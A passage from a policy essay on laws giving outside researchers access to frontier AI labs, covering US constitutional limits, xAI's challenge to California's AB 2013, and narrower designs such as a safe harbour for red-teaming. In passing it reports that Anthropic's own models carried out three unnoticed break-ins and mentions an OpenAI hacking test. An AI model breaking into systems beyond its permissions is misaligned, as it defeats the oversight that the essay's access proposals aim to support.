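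The number of requests from academics would probably be manageable. In Europe, researchers filed 49 applications for non-public data in nearly seven months, or about two for each service the rules covered. AI labs might receive more, but a regulator could limit how many each lab had to handle at once.

If a lab had to wait for an evaluator's approval before every release, a shortage of evaluators would seriously delay useful products along with dangerous ones. Massachusetts's proposal would have evaluators report on a fixed schedule instead, but a lab could then release a model before anyone outside had examined it.

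### What American courts might not allow

Courts could strike down an access law even if the access it required were cheap and secure. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, the Fourth limits searches, and the Fifth requires compensation when the government takes property.

The main recent case on compelled speech is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report to the state how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment. Government has more freedom to make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products, but the court thought California was asking companies for opinions on contested subjects.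 The state later agreed not to enforce those provisions.

On that reasoning, California could more safely ask a lab how many hours its agents ran unsupervised than which chatbot answers the lab considers extremist. An assessment of catastrophic risk falls in between, because it contains both facts and a judgement on a disputed question.

xAI is now testing these limits. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data that addresses twelve topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains. In December 2025 xAI sued, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* notes that the company invoked the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

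In March a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, filed a brief supporting greater transparency (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

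The March ruling suggests that a lab will have to identify particular secrets and explain the harm, though it does not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional. If xAI wins on free speech grounds, the decision would threaten disclosure duties more than access rights, because a lab that opens its records does not have to say anything, and a report an evaluator publishes is the evaluator's own speech. Massachusetts's plan to let evaluators publish their own findings is therefore safer from a free speech challenge than a law that makes the lab publish them.

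The law on searches affects how an access right would work. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and owners who refused could go to jail. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck this rule down because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. An access law should therefore let a lab challenge a demand before a judge or an independent official, and penalise the lab only if it loses and still refuses. The law should also require the lab to preserve its logs as soon as the demand arrives, so that it can't alter them while the challenge is decided.

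Surprise inspections are harder to justify. Inspectors can visit closely regulated businesses, such as mines and gun dealers, without a warrant, but the court in *Patel* counted only four such industries and refused to add hotels. It would probably not add frontier AI yet, since states have only just begun to regulate it. Inspectors could still get an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime and which a judge can issue without telling the lab.

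Giving access to researchers who aren't government inspectors raises a further problem. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter the farms. The Court distinguished this from ordinary government health and safety inspections. A law that gave professors desks inside a lab might be too similar to the union rule, but remote access to records through a secure system would be less of a problem.

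Trade secrets can be property too. Monsanto had to give test data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell pesticides. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that disclosing such data could be a taking that required compensation if the law guaranteed confidentiality when the company submitted them. The law did so for trade secrets between 1972 and 1978, so Monsanto could have a claim for data from those years. The company had no claim for data it submitted after 1978, because it knew that the agency might disclose them and applied to sell pesticides anyway.

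Before labs create the records, an access law should therefore say what outsiders may publish from them. Applying the law to older records is riskier. Applying it to records of unreleased models is also riskier, because Monsanto got permission to sell a product in exchange for its data, while a lab that only uses a model internally seeks no such permission.

A Massachusetts law required cigarette companies to disclose the ingredients of each brand and allowed officials to publish them for the sake of public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held that this was an unconstitutional taking. The state's AI proposal should be easier to defend because it lets labs redact trade secrets. Judges are likely to accept confidential access more readily than compulsory publication.

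### Laws that compel less

A legislature worried about these drawbacks could pass a narrower law. Each design below avoids some of them, but none gives outsiders everything they want to see.

| Design | Objections it mostly answers | Objections it leaves standing | What researchers would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for good-faith research | Trade secrets, burden, shortage and narrowness of evaluators | Misuse by people posing as researchers | Nearly all internal information |
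| Duty to give reasons for refusing access | Trade secrets, security, most of the burden | Shortage of evaluators, compelled speech | Whatever the lab refuses to show |
| Access only after serious incidents | Routine burden, delay to releases | Trade secrets, security, shortage of evaluators | Slow changes and incidents nobody noticed |
| Regulator that vets researchers | Unqualified or conflicted researchers, careless security | Trade secrets, delay, limits on what a court will allow | Depends on what the regulator can order |

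In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing released models in good faith. To qualify, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, usually keep them confidential for 90 days, and leave other people's data alone.

They had good reason to ask, since most of the seven companies they examined forbade tests that try to make a model break its safety rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted work. Meta and Anthropic offered legal protection for conventional security research, but kept "sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. OpenAI widened its protection to include academic research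 on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal.

Companies now promise researchers more protection, but the law provides hardly any more than before. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if a third party does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows researchers to publish flaws but asks them to notify the company and coordinate the timing.

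In August, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, from the researchers' rights project disclose.io, examined ten state measures and the FRONTIER Act and found no safe harbour in any of them. The Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers, but researchers can't enforce that policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing.

Protecting researchers from lawsuits would not always be enough. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, the safety filters on commercial models blocked its staff from using them to analyse the attack, so they had to use a model they could run themselves. Labs could relax such filters for approved researchers, but would need to know who was asking. Longpre and colleagues propose judging researchers mostly by their conduct afterwards. That works well enough for a discovery about bias, but it is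 too late if a model has already given a stranger instructions for a weapon. They also suggest letting universities and non-profits vet people in advance, which seems better for dangerous subjects.

**A duty to give reasons.** Charnock and colleagues advise labs to explain their refusals of access. A statute could make this a duty and also require labs to publish a list of refusals. Outsiders would then know when a lab was withholding something, which they often can't tell now. Under a similar rule, British listed companies have for decades had to comply with a code of corporate governance or explain why they don't. Many of their explanations have been boilerplate, and a lab could likewise cite "trade secret" for every refusal. If the law required a detailed justification, the lab might argue that this was compelled speech. A requirement to record only the request, the refusal and its legal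 ground would be easier to defend.

**Access after an incident.** Brundage and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues all want serious incidents to trigger investigations, in addition to regular assessments. A law could be limited to these investigations. After an aircraft accident, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony, and Congress has barred the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI incidents would address labs' reasonable fear that an investigator's report could be used against them in court. Charnock and colleagues note that a court made the bank Capital One give a consultant's report on a data breach to the people suing it.

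An investigator with these powers could have asked OpenAI's managers why they let the hacking test continue. But AI incidents can be harder to notice than plane crashes. Anthropic took months to notice three break-ins by its own models. A law that allows investigations only after an incident also depends on how it defines an incident, and California's definition is narrow. Such a law would not help a forecaster who wants to know how quickly AI is taking over research.

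**Vetting by a regulator.** Under Europe's Article 40, officials vet researchers instead of platforms doing so. In the United States, vetting could exclude people with poor security or a stake in a rival lab. An independent official could also hear a lab's objections before any penalty, as *Patel* requires.

However, the regulator could also introduce bias. The White House has already planned to bring senior officials from the federal testing centre under its control, and an administration could approve researchers who share its views. Longpre and colleagues would give much of the vetting to universities and non-profits, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing power. They also warn that labs might accept only a few friendly partners, so a law would have to take that choice away from the labs.
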